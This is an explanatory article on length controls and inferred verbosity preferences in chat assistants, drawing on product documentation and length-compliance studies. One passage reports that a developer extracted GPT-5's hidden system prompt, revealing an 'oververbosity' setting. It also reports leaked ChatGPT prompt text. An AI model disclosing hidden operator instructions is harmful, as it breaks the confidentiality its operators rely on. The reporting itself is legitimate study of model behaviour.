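# Verbosity settings and inferred length preferences in AI assistants

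## Length settings and length judgements in chat assistants

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. In most requests, the user doesn't say how long the reply should be. The user, or the company that runs the assistant, may have stated a preference in advance, for instance by typing "keep answers short" into a settings page. Otherwise, the model has to judge from the request, and from whatever it has of earlier conversations, how much the user wants to read. Designers can rely on the stated preference, rely on the model's judgement, or treat the setting as a default that any single request can override.

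Elaboration is the explanation, caveats, examples and alternatives that an answer includes beyond the minimum that meets the request. A standing setting is a preference that someone states once and that then applies to many later requests. Per-request inference is the model's judgement of how much elaboration the person wants, based on the current message and the conversation around it.

Elaboration and length often increase together, but they are different. A working computer game may need two hundred lines of code, none of which is elaboration. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes sample answers for its response styles, including answers to a prompt asking for a simple maze game. The default style opens with two sentences about the grid and the arrow keys, while the "Efficient" style has no introduction. The user needs the whole program in both cases, so the answers differ in the text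 around it.

Git is a program that records the history of a set of files, usually source code, as a series of snapshots called commits. A developer who has used it for ten years and asks "How do I undo my last git commit?" has probably forgotten the exact spelling of a command. A good answer is `git reset --soft HEAD~1` and perhaps nothing else, because every further sentence would take this developer more time to read. The command removes the latest commit from the current line of history and keeps the changes, ready to commit again.

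A student in the second week of a programming course can type the same eight words and need a much longer answer. The student may not know that `--soft` matters, or that `--hard` also resets the files and discards uncommitted edits. Git can usually recover a removed commit for some weeks because it logs its recent positions, but it mostly can't recover edits that were never committed. If the student has already pushed the commit (uploaded it to a copy that other people use), removing it locally makes the two histories differ. `git revert HEAD`, which adds a new commit reversing the old one, is then safer. Explaining all this takes two or three paragraphs. Some of that explanation is arguably not elaboration, because an answer that gets a beginner into trouble hardly meets the request.

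The wording of the question does not show which of these two people is asking. A standing setting might, if the developer had saved "just give me the command" or the student had saved "I'm new to this, explain the risks". Earlier messages might too, if the student asked ten minutes ago what a repository is. Without either, the model has to guess. A developer who gets three paragraphs skims to the code, but a student who gets a bare command may run it on a commit that classmates already have, without knowing there was a risk to ask about. Preferences can also change with the subject, and the same developer may want a long answer about tax.

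When nobody has stated a preference, answers tend to be long. One likely cause is training, in which developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer that wins. Raters often pick the longer one, so the training rewards length along with quality. Companies can also make answers shorter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe two such changes in May 2026, first a new default model with tighter, more direct answers and then an update to it with "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". By that description, a user who had never changed a setting would have got shorter answers by June.

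### The controls in ChatGPT

ChatGPT and the programming interface (API) through which other companies use OpenAI's models offer six ways to state a preference that can affect length. In rough order of arrival:

- System prompts, which OpenAI opened to developers in March 2023: instructions from the company or developer that the model reads before the user's message.
- Custom instructions, July 2023: free text that a user saves in settings and that ChatGPT adds to every conversation.
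- Saved memory, in testing from February 2024: notes about a user that ChatGPT keeps and brings into later conversations.
- Presets, 2025: ready-made response styles on a menu, among them "Efficient".
- The verbosity parameter, August 2025: an API field with the values low, medium and high, which nudges the length of the final answer.
- Characteristics, December 2025: separate More, Default and Less settings for particular features of style.

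Only the verbosity parameter is about length and nothing else, and it belongs to developers. People who use the ChatGPT app never see it.

Instead, users mostly state their length preferences in free text. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) presents the feature as a way to avoid repetition. Its examples include a teacher who no longer has to say in each conversation that the class is third-grade science, and a family whose grocery list should always serve six. Users can set length the same way, and OpenAI Academy's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) lists level of detail among the things they can specify. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on paid plans from 1,500 characters to 5,000, enough for a user to ask for bare commands in programming and full explanations everywhere else. OpenAI warned at the 2023 launch that the model might overlook instructions or apply them where the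 user had not intended. The second failure is more relevant to length because an instruction like "be brief" has no stated scope, and a developer who wrote it with git in mind may not have been thinking of medical questions.

Saved memory can hold the same kind of preference without the user opening a settings page. Since June 2026 OpenAI has been moving users to a version of memory that updates itself, with the assistant selecting the details it treats as most important. This makes it harder to distinguish a preference the user stated from one the system inferred. An icon under a reply opens a list of the memories, past chats and custom instructions that helped to personalise it, though OpenAI cautions that the list may leave out some influences. In April 2026 OpenAI also introduced fast answers for common factual questions, which don't use memory or past chats. Users can switch the feature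 off.

The presets, which OpenAI added in 2025, are cruder. OpenAI revised them that November, renaming "Robot" as "Efficient", which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes as concise and plain. OpenAI still listed Efficient in September 2026. In one of the company's sample comparisons, on whether ants farm fungi, the default answer is 78 words long and the Efficient answer is 37. Both are yes, with a description of ants growing fungus on plant material, but the shorter one omits the name of the fungus, the chewing of leaves into mulch, and the ants' work in weeding and protecting the crop. OpenAI picked these samples for a help page, and several of the default answers break off before the end, so they don't measure how much shorter Efficient is in daily use.

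The examples do show that the Efficient preset changes more than length. For someone about to give a big presentation, the default reply recommends a slow breath, eye contact and a pause. The Efficient reply recommends choosing one core message and repeating it, which is different advice as well as shorter. For someone fretting over an unanswered text message, the default reply offers reassurance that such worry is normal, while the Efficient reply is "You are assuming intent from silence." A person might well want fewer words without the bluntness, but the preset combines the two.

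### The missing length control

For a while, OpenAI seemed likely to let users set length separately from other aspects of style. When it announced GPT‑5.1 on 12 November 2025, it wrote that preferences on chat style vary between people and even between one person's conversations, and that it was testing direct controls with a limited number of users. These users could adjust how concise, warm and "scannable" the answers were, and how often they included emojis.

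The released version came out on 19 December. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) listed its four options as warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. The release kept three of the November qualities, with "scannable" becoming headers and lists, and replaced conciseness with enthusiasm.

In September 2026, the opening lines of OpenAI's help page for these settings, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, listed brevity first among the things a user could adjust, but none of the controls below adjusted it. The page had the same four controls and the same mention of brevity in December 2026. The release notes from the launch to the end of November 2026 contain no length control either. The nearest thing is a slider, introduced in August 2026, for how much thought ChatGPT puts into a response. It doesn't control length, since a model can think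 for a long time about the git question and still return one line.

The existing Characteristics don't give users an indirect way to control length. OpenAI defines "less warm" and "less enthusiastic" so that the length and completeness of the response stay the same, and in its examples for warmth, the warm and neutral sets of interview tips are each 26 words long. Headers and lists affect how long an answer looks, but a user who turns them down to get a shorter answer may get a longer one. In OpenAI's example, the checklist version has 30 words and the plain-paragraph version has 39, partly because the paragraph includes the reason for researching the company.

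It's unclear why OpenAI dropped the conciseness control between November and December. Engadget connected the new controls with complaints that GPT‑5 sounded colder than the model before it, which would explain why warmth and enthusiasm came first, but not why OpenAI removed a control it was already testing. The company may have thought that Efficient covered the need, or found in the test that a length control made answers worse, but there is no public evidence for either guess. A ChatGPT user who wants shorter answers in an otherwise unchanged voice has to ask for them in custom instructions or in the conversation.

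### Claude, Gemini and Mistral

Anthropic's assistant Claude once let users choose between Formal, Concise and Explanatory styles, a feature described in Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* (November 2024). For the git question, Concise would suit the developer and Explanatory the student. By June 2026 Anthropic had decided to remove all three. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, the styles menu disappears, and styles that users wrote themselves become skills, which are stored sets of instructions that a user switches on and then calls up with a typed command. Anthropic suggests that everyone else describe the behaviour they want in their account's general instructions. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, these apply to every conversation, while project instructions cover only the chats inside one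 project. A student could therefore ask for full explanations in a coursework project without affecting other chats.

Claude also has memory, which Anthropic extended to all users in March 2026. Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, lists how a person likes responses formatted among the details Claude stores. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since August users have been able to edit or delete each remembered item, and memory is on by default for individual plans.

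While the chat app was losing its Concise style, Anthropic added one to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in August (Anthropic, 2026). Replies in this style lead with the result and leave out preamble and narration, but the work is meant to be as thorough as before. Error reports, security warnings and requests to confirm a destructive action are exempt and keep their full text, so a programmer who has chosen short replies should still see the whole warning before the tool discards uncommitted files.

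Google's Gemini app follows the common pattern of combining free-text instructions with memory. Google introduced Saved info, a place for lasting instructions, in November 2024 and added automatic recall of past chats in August 2025.

The French company Mistral AI lets users choose a tone and write their own instructions in a text box. *Set custom instructions*, the guide for its assistant Work, gives "Keep responses concise" as a sample entry. New instructions apply only to new tasks, whereas changes to ChatGPT's presets or custom instructions also apply to existing conversations. Mistral advises users to keep instructions short and specific, and to tell the assistant "something it can't infer from your prompts alone". The developer's "just give me the command" fits this advice, because the assistant can't tell from the git question who is asking.

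## How a stated preference reaches the model and which instruction wins

A language model responds by continuing the text it is given. Most length controls add to this text. A custom instruction such as "keep answers short" works much as if the user had typed it with each question.

According to OpenAI, the text assembled for a request through its API begins with a hidden system message containing OpenAI's own instructions, followed by descriptions of any tools, the developer's instructions, and then the conversation. A user's question, such as "How do I undo my last git commit?", can be a very small part of what the model reads before it answers.

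A stated preference can be lost before it reaches the model. Developers can put instructions in a separate `instructions` field, but the API does not carry this field over when a developer continues from an earlier response, according to *Create a model response*, OpenAI's reference page for the API's main type of request. A developer who sends "be brief" in this field has to send it again with the next question. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to read, ChatGPT drops part of it and gives priority to the newest and most relevant parts, according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). A request for short answers from two hundred messages ago may therefore no longer be there. A saved note only has an effect if the memory system brings it into the conversation.

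This text makes a short answer more likely but can't enforce one. If a developer writes "answer in under 50 words", the API doesn't stop the model from writing more. Models also follow some length instructions much better than others.

### Token caps

A developer who needs a guaranteed limit can set `max_output_tokens`, which caps everything the model generates for a response, including the hidden reasoning it produces before the answer. When the model reaches the limit, it stops, and the API marks the response as incomplete.

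OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* warns that this can happen before the model has written any visible text, in which case the developer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning and only 162 were the answer. A developer who saw an answer of that length and set a seemingly generous cap of 300 would probably have received nothing. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together when starting out, which is far too high a limit to shorten a git answer.

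Switching reasoning off may not solve this. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported setting caps of 300, 400 and 500 tokens on an answer that would normally take about 500. Each time, the API returned no text and counted all the tokens as reasoning. This is one developer's account, but it matches the general warning in OpenAI's guide.

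Even when a cap leaves some visible text, it doesn't make the answer concise, because it cuts whatever comes last, regardless of importance. If an answer to the student's git question starts with the command and ends with the warning about commits that other people already have, the cap removes the warning. Caps are useful for limiting costs and for stopping a model that would otherwise go on for pages. OpenAI offers no minimum number of tokens and tells developers who want a longer answer to ask for one in the prompt.

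### OpenAI's verbosity parameter

OpenAI recommends the low setting of its verbosity parameter for interfaces that need very little prose, and the high setting for audits, teaching and handing work to someone else. Medium is the default. Developers can change the setting without changing the prompt. The parameter doesn't affect how much the model reasons before answering, which developers set separately with `reasoning.effort`. PromptHub, which publishes advice on prompting, says verbosity doesn't affect the model's calls to outside tools either.

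OpenAI demonstrated the parameter on GPT‑5 mini with two prompts, one for a poem about a boy and his first dog and the other for a Python program that sorts a million random numbers.

| Verbosity | Poem (output tokens) | Sorting program (output tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 560 | 575 |
| Medium | 849 | 943 |
| High | 1,288 | 2,381 |

These are single runs, and the token counts include reasoning, which makes the parameter's effect look smaller than it was. The low-verbosity poem is 189 words long and the high-verbosity poem is 739, nearly four times as many, but the token count rose only by a factor of 2.3. At a typical 1.3 tokens per English word, the model would have used roughly 300 reasoning tokens on each poem. This rough estimate is consistent with verbosity changing the length of the answer but not of the reasoning.

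The code in the sorting programs differs, as well as the text around it. At low, the model wrote a short script that sorts the numbers, times the sort and prints the first and last ten values. At medium, it added a check that the result was in order, a fixed seed so that the program produces the same numbers each time, and two notes on performance. At high, it included a choice of two sorting methods, several command-line options, usage examples and advice on memory. A developer who chooses high to get better explanations may also get a larger program to maintain. OpenAI concluded from the example that the parameter preserves correctness, but two prompts are too few to establish this.

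### The "oververbosity" number

OpenAI documents what the parameter does but not how it works. Developers have learned what they know about the mechanism from leaked prompts and forum posts.

In August 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported that GPT‑5 gave the correct date when he asked for it through the API (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison, 2025). The model could only have known the date if something had supplied it. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", the model gave the same date in French. So there was hidden text, and the developer's system prompt did not replace it.

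Another developer, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appears to be that text. It sets the "desired oververbosity" of the final answer to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. An answer at 1 has only what is needed to satisfy the request, in concise wording. An answer at 10 is as detailed as possible, with context, explanations and perhaps several examples. The scale measures elaboration more than length, since a long program with no commentary could still count as a 1. The number "should be treated only as a *default*", and the model is to defer to any length requirement from the user or the developer.

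Willison couldn't reproduce the extraction but thought it was probably accurate, because similar wording had already leaked from ChatGPT. He also asked GPT‑5 what its oververbosity setting was, without mentioning a number, and the model replied that it was about 3 out of 10.

The numbers seem to change between versions. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that in GPT‑5.1 low corresponds to 1, medium to 2 and high to 5. The same post describes a fixed hidden instruction to be concise and add depth only on request, which developers who wanted something else would have to counter in their own instructions. The thread began with a complaint that low had no effect when reasoning was off, but the developer who posted the numbers found that the setting did reach the model. If the numbers are right, low and medium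 are only one step apart on a ten-point scale, and the fixed instruction pushes towards brevity at both, so a user might well notice no difference.

OpenAI's caching documentation offers some indirect evidence that the verbosity setting reaches the model as text. The API can save computation by reusing earlier work when a new prompt begins exactly like a previous one. OpenAI lists changing the verbosity setting as one reason this reuse can fail. That would happen if the setting were a line near the top of the prompt, though OpenAI could have other reasons for keeping the caches separate.

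ChatGPT also has hidden instructions. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt* reproduces what it presents as the ChatGPT prompt of 7 August 2025, which includes instructions to explain complex topics patiently and comprehensively and to adapt teaching to the user's apparent proficiency. If the prompt is genuine, OpenAI made thoroughness the default but also told the model to judge each user's needs.

### Verbosity in the GPT‑6 models

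In November 2026 the API reference, which uses GPT‑6 Astra in its sample response, still listed the parameter with the same three values and medium as the default. The documentation is less explicit about which models support it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* carries over the API capabilities of GPT‑5.6 without naming verbosity, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's own page, lists its reasoning levels but doesn't mention verbosity. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* doesn't include verbosity among the parameters that developers must remove. None of these documents gives a number for low, medium or high, so the leaked values may not apply to current models.

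OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to set the usual level of detail with the verbosity parameter and to state what a particular task needs in the prompt. The makers of the code editor Cursor have used a version of this, setting verbosity low overall and asking for fuller code in the prompt. For short answers, OpenAI suggests naming what the model must keep, such as the conclusion, the supporting evidence, any material caveat and the next step, so that the model can cut introductions and repetition first.

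Default length also varies between models. OpenAI describes GPT‑5.6 as more concise than GPT‑5.5, GPT‑6 Astra as inclined to detailed, formatted answers, and GPT‑6.2 Astra as more concise than earlier models. It advises developers switching to GPT‑5.6 or GPT‑6.2 to reconsider instructions like "be concise". An instruction that trimmed a wordy model to the right length may make a terser one leave out too much. Users with old custom instructions face the same problem, and many won't know the model has changed.

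### The chain of command

When two instructions conflict, the Model Spec ranks them by who gave them. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines, the lowest level, are defaults that OpenAI expects people to want to change. Within a level, a later message overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. Quoted text has no authority, so if a user pastes in an email that includes "keep your reply under 50 words", the model should not apply that limit to its own answer.

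OpenAI gives the amount of explanation as one example of why defaults are necessary. If someone asks for code and gives no other context, it is unclear whether the assistant should explain the code in detail or just supply something that runs. OpenAI argues that a model could in theory work this out from general principles each time, but that this is impractical and makes behaviour less predictable. It prefers to set a guideline that users and developers can override.

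Some defaults in the Model Spec change only with an explicit instruction, but context, background knowledge or the user's history can also override a guideline. A student who asks what a repository is gives the model a reason to explain more, even without mentioning length. OpenAI described the same Model Spec chain of command again in 2026.

Under this ranking, a developer can ask for short answers in two ways, which have opposite results when a user asks for a long explanation. A developer message such as "Every answer must be under 50 words" outranks the user, so the model should refuse the request. The low verbosity setting, if the leaked text is accurate, reaches the model in OpenAI's own hidden message, which outranks the developer but instructs the model to defer to anyone who states a length. The user should then get the long explanation.

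Many cases will be less clear, because under the Model Spec the model considers the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Suppose a developer writes only "be brief" in the prompt. If the application displays answers on a watch, the screen can't usefully show a full walk-through, so the model should probably keep its answer short even when a user asks for one. If the developer just dislikes padding, giving a user the walk-through they asked for doesn't violate the instruction. The words "be brief" fit both cases, so a developer who cares about the difference has to state the reason.

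OpenAI doesn't allow personal settings in ChatGPT to override anything above the guideline level, so a preference for brevity shouldn't remove a warning that a higher rule requires. OpenAI wants people to have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but losing an afternoon's uncommitted work to a git command is unlikely to count as safety-critical, so the student doesn't get much protection from this rule. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

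### How ChatGPT combines presets, memory and instructions

OpenAI has published more specific rules for ChatGPT's presets, which work alongside custom instructions and saved memories. If a saved memory conflicts with the preset, the memory may override the preset or weaken its effect. Instructions during a conversation can also adjust the preset. A user who has chosen Efficient and then asks for a detailed explanation should get one, possibly in Efficient's plain tone.

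Presets don't cover everything ChatGPT writes. If a user asks for an email draft, a social media post, a résumé or code, the tone and style should follow the request and its context. A user who has selected Efficient and asks for a letter of condolence shouldn't get a curt one. In OpenAI's sorting example, however, the API's verbosity setting changed the program itself. A developer who moves a product from a ChatGPT-style preset to a verbosity setting could therefore find that the generated code changes along with the conversation.

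The rules don't rank custom instructions against saved memories. OpenAI says both can add nuance to a preset, but doesn't explain what happens if they conflict or where either one appears in the text the model reads.

### The git question with four preferences

Suppose a company has built a coding tutor on OpenAI's API, with its own settings page and memory of each user. The company has set verbosity to low. One user has saved the custom instruction "be brief", and the tutor's memory has a note that this user is learning git. The user writes, "How do I undo my last git commit? Walk me through it."

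The model should follow the request for a walk-through. Low verbosity is only a default, and the request overrides it under both the leaked text and OpenAI's advice to put task-specific requirements in the prompt. The custom instruction's authority depends on how the company passes it on. If the tutor includes it as a message from the user, the request supersedes it because it comes later at the same level. If the tutor copies it into the developer's instructions, it formally outranks the user, who would then be unable to change their own preference. The company can't have intended this, and a model that considers intent should still give the walk-through. But the company would do better to avoid the conflict by writing "this user prefers brief answers unless they ask for more".

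The saved note doesn't conflict with the others because it records a fact about the user, contains no instruction about length, and supports the same kind of answer as the message. It's most useful for deciding what to explain. An experienced developer who asks for a walk-through may want to know how git moves its pointers, while a learner needs to know which command is safe.

"Be brief" can still apply to whatever the message leaves unspecified. The user asked for steps and reasons, not for a history of version control or five alternatives. A good answer might start with `git status`, which usually shows whether the local branch is ahead of the shared copy. It would then give the reset command for a commit that is only local and the revert command for one that other people already have. With a sentence explaining each step and a warning about `--hard`, this takes about a hundred words.

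If the company had also set `max_output_tokens` to 100 to save money, that hard cap would apply regardless of how the four preferences ranked, and the user might get half the steps or a blank reply.

Without "Walk me through it", the case is less clear. The user has explicitly asked for brevity, and the only reason to say more is a note that they are learning. ChatGPT's memory rule would not settle this even if the tutor adopted it, because it concerns memories that give style guidance and conflict with a preset. Under the Model Spec, a user's history can override a guideline, but "be brief" is an explicit user instruction, which ranks above a guideline, so the case for brevity is stronger. The model could reasonably give the command and add one sentence saying to use `git revert HEAD` instead if the commit has already been pushed to a shared repository. This would keep the answer brief while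 covering the mistake a learner is most likely to make.

If the note had instead read "wants full explanations while learning", the user would have two contradictory stated preferences, and the published rules would offer very little help in choosing between them. The rule that a later message wins was written for messages in a conversation. It doesn't define "later" for saved preferences, which could mean the one saved more recently or the one the tutor places further down the prompt. The model could ask the user which one applies, but that would take an extra exchange over a one-line command.

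It's also unclear how long a request for more detail should last. Under the Model Spec, a model that can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject should lean towards assuming the earlier context still applies, while considering how much time has passed. If the user asks two minutes later how to restore a deleted file, another walk-through is probably right. If the same user returns to the conversation the next morning and asks for the command to rename a branch, it may be better to follow "be brief".

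## The case for stated settings, and how far models obey them

People who favour stated settings start from how much users differ. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, including ChatGPT, argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (November 2025) that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". ChatGPT had more than 800 million users at the time, and OpenAI's user research had found that some people want very direct, neutral replies, while others want empathy and conversation. Simo compared ChatGPT with human assistants, who would be much less useful if they could all act in only one way.

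The same argument applies to length. A default halfway between the git developer's one line and the student's three paragraphs would be too long for one and too short for the other. Both people type the same question, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better, but it could distinguish them using one sentence in a settings page.

A written preference is also easy to check. If a line reading "be brief" makes answers too short, the user can find it and reword or delete it, whereas they may never find out what the assistant picked up over forty conversations. Simo notes that some people turn memory off and delete every chat. A written setting works for them and for new users, who have no history to learn from. It also avoids relying on memory systems that, according to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), can't yet reliably adapt an assistant's behaviour to a user's changing preferences.

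Users can state a preference without searching through menus. In a November 2025 test of style controls, described in OpenAI's GPT‑5.1 announcement, ChatGPT could detect when a user asked for a certain style and offer to save it as a setting. The user decided whether to accept, and could later change or remove the setting.

Developers also want repeatable behaviour. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a verbosity parameter in its configuration file. The notes to the code change that added it, *feat(gpt5): add model_verbosity for GPT‑5 via Responses API*, list the aims as steering length "without prompt surgery", keeping prompts stable and making behaviour "explicit and repeatable". An agent's prompt can run to several pages, and a new sentence about brevity might also change how the agent comments its code or reports errors. In Codex, a programmer can instead set verbosity to low in the file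 and override it with high for a single run. If the chosen model doesn't support the setting, Codex ignores it and logs a warning. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, has to work out from the answers that a custom instruction has had no effect.

Simo argued for more than settings. By her account, most people want a single assistant that adapts to the context, with directness at some times and empathy at others. Many prefer a few guided choices to a long list of options, while power users want much finer control. Settings also don't help users who never open the settings page.

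### Instructions that don't stick

The main objection is that a setting helps only if the model obeys it. Simo admitted in the essay that custom instructions "didn't always work the way they should". Simo's examples were a user who banned em dashes and still got them, and a personality that drifted during a conversation. Simo wrote that custom instructions would hold over multiple turns with GPT‑5.1.

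OpenAI illustrated the improvement with a conversation in which the user tells the model to always respond with six words, asks where to travel this summer, and then asks "why there?" GPT‑5 acknowledges the rule in exactly six words. Its travel answer begins with a six-word question suggesting Japan but continues for another 38 words, with reasons, alternatives and an offer of more suggestions. Its third reply is six words again. All three of GPT‑5.1's replies are six words long.

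OpenAI chose to publish this one conversation, and the announcement gives no error rate for either model, but the example still helps show how a model can fail to follow an instruction. GPT‑5 followed the rule before and after the travel question, so the rule was still available to it. It seems to have reverted to its usual way of answering a travel question. Strict obedience can also leave an answer unclear. GPT‑5.1's travel answer names five countries and gives the explanation "Scenery culture cuisine climate friendly locals", without indicating which country has what.

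Users have made similar complaints. In *Custom Instructions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person reported that ChatGPT ignored "Give short answers" in the settings, and that a reminder in the chat worked for about two replies. Another put the failure rate at nine in ten. Neither named a model or posted a conversation. People whose instructions work also have little reason to start a thread, so these reports can't show how common the problem is.

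### Numbers and adjectives

"Keep it concise" and "use at most 50 words" are both requests for brevity, but models respond to them very differently. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, summarise thousands of video transcripts under many different length instructions. They recorded how often summaries came within a set tolerance of the target word count, but counted only exact matches for sentence and bullet-point targets.

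| Length instruction | Average words | Summaries that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | – |
| "long" | 343 | – |
| "concise" | 133 | – |
| "short" | 127 | – |
| 50 words | 50 | 80% |
| 100 words | 98 | 84% |
| 200 words | 170 | 27% |
| 1 sentence | 51 | 99% |
| 3 sentences | 92 | 99% |
| 3 bullet points | 155 | almost 100% |

Asking for a "concise" summary cut the average length by less than a fifth. The standard deviation was 48 words, so a good share of the "concise" summaries must have been longer than the average summary with no length instruction. "Short" and "brief" had about the same effect. A user who wanted 50 words and wrote "concise" would usually have got more than 100.

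Sentence and bullet-point counts are a more misleading guide to length. The model almost always produced the number requested, but it made each sentence or bullet point longer when fewer were requested. One-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while sentences in eight-sentence summaries averaged 22. Three bullet points came to 155 words, hardly fewer than with no instruction, and five came to 200. A user who asks for bullet points to get a shorter answer can therefore get the right number of bullet points without the answer being any shorter.

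The table slightly overstates how closely the model follows length instructions, because Retkowski and Waibel began each of its replies with a restatement of the instruction, which someone using a chat app can't do. Without this, the average for the 50-word target was 53, but the standard deviation rose from about 5 words to 17. Llama 3 8B is also small and old. Retkowski and Waibel found broadly similar biases in other models, but larger current models may well respond more strongly to "concise". *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models told to be concise often still used more words than necessary.

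Specifying a length in numbers has its own problems. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including answering questions, summarising and creative writing. It combined each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction: exactly, at most, or at least that length.

When told to match a length exactly, OpenAI's o3‑mini did best, missing the target by 13% on average. GPT‑4o missed by 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 28%, and some small models missed by far more. Half of the ten targets were above 500 words, so these averages are a better guide to long documents than to chat answers.

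Zhang and colleagues also scored each answer out of 100, with a larger penalty for answers that are too short than for answers that are too long. If *d* is the deviation as a fraction of the target, the score for an exact-length instruction is 100·e^(5*d*) when the answer is short (*d* is negative) and 100·e^(−2*d*) when it is long. An answer 10% too short scores 61, and one 10% too long scores 82. They reasoned that a reader can delete extra text. Someone who asked for brevity would probably want the larger penalty to fall on answers that are too long.

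Even with this generous treatment of long answers, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60 on exact lengths. On "at most" instructions, 19 models scored above 90. GPT‑4o scored 49 on exact lengths and 97 on "at most" instructions. A maximum is easier to satisfy because any sufficiently short answer meets it, but it is also closer to what most people who want brevity mean, since they don't care whether they get 38 words or 50.

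Models miss length targets partly because they are poor at estimating how much they have written. Zhang and colleagues asked models to report their own word counts. In the examples they present, models that exceeded short limits reported too few words, and models that fell short of long targets reported too many. GLM‑4‑9B‑Chat, a small Chinese model, reported whatever number the instruction had specified. Models that reason before answering can partly compensate. With reasoning enabled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft, counted its words and revised it, which helped with short targets but not with long ones.

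### Limits that act as targets

Newer models keep within short word limits quite well. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with caps between 50 and 1,000 words and with no cap. They were studying political emphasis, but they also recorded the lengths of the answers. Each figure below is an average over all the questions, with five answers to each.

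| Model | 50-word cap | 200-word cap | 1,000-word cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT‑4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| GLM‑5.2 | 44 | 168 | 587 | 382 |
| Qwen3.7‑Plus | 43 | 163 | 571 | 373 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41 | 143 | 442 | 317 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

No model's average exceeded any cap. Some individual answers probably did, since an average of 49 words under a 50-word cap leaves little room for variation. Uncapped answers ran from 181 to 441 words, so a 50-word cap shortened them by a factor of five to nine.

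In the 1,000-word column, every model wrote more than it did with no cap, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, even though a cap of 1,000 words shouldn't affect a model that would have written 422 anyway. The number apparently served as a hint about the expected length as well as a limit. A user who adds "never more than 1,000 words" to custom instructions to prevent the occasional essay could get longer answers every day.

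Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, found something similar when they asked models to comment on 1,227 photographs from an online critique forum. Alibaba's Qwen3.5‑397B averaged 377 words with a minimal prompt and no length limit. It averaged 119 when told to write 50 to 150 words, and 48 when told to write 30 to 60. When the range was 50 to 150, all nine models averaged between 101 and 151 words, in the upper half of that range or just above it. The forum's human critics, who had no instruction, averaged 54.

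Obedience also varied with model strength. GPT‑5.5, Kimi‑K2.6 and Gemma‑4‑31B kept to the 50–150 range every time, while some smaller models did so less than half the time. Together with the results of Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, this suggests that strong models in 2026 can usually keep a single reply within a short numerical limit. The six-word demonstration would probably be unremarkable now. Neither study tested words like "concise" on their own, and both gave the limit with the question, unlike a standing setting.

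### Long conversations

A standing setting has to keep working after many questions, most of which have nothing to do with length. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. Its 1,446 instructions came from real conversations with chatbots and covered style, format, language and numerical limits, such as "Answer in at most 100 words." A simulated user gave an instruction and then asked everyday questions, and another model judged whether each reply still complied.

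Across 11 models, accuracy in following a single instruction from the first turn fell by 26% on average between the first and fiftieth replies. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of them, it fell by up to 12%. Accuracy fell by 38% on average when the user gave three instructions together at the start, and by 63% when the user introduced them one at a time, with a visible drop after each new instruction.

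In a separate check, the judge wrongly rejected about one in nine compliant answers, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than recorded. These errors shouldn't produce a decline over the conversation, though, because the judge assessed each reply independently. A more serious limitation here is that Canaverde and colleagues pooled length with other kinds of instruction. They also tested mostly open models, plus one inexpensive proprietary one, so their results don't show how much the strongest assistants drift.

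The failures depended on how long ago the instruction came as well as on its content. When the user replaced the instruction every five or ten turns, accuracy returned each time to about its initial level, then fell faster than before. This fits the forum complaint about a reminder that lasted two replies. It also suggests that a product could keep a length preference effective by repeating it near each new question instead of placing it once at the start. OpenAI doesn't publish where ChatGPT puts custom instructions, so it's hard to know how much of this drift applies to them.

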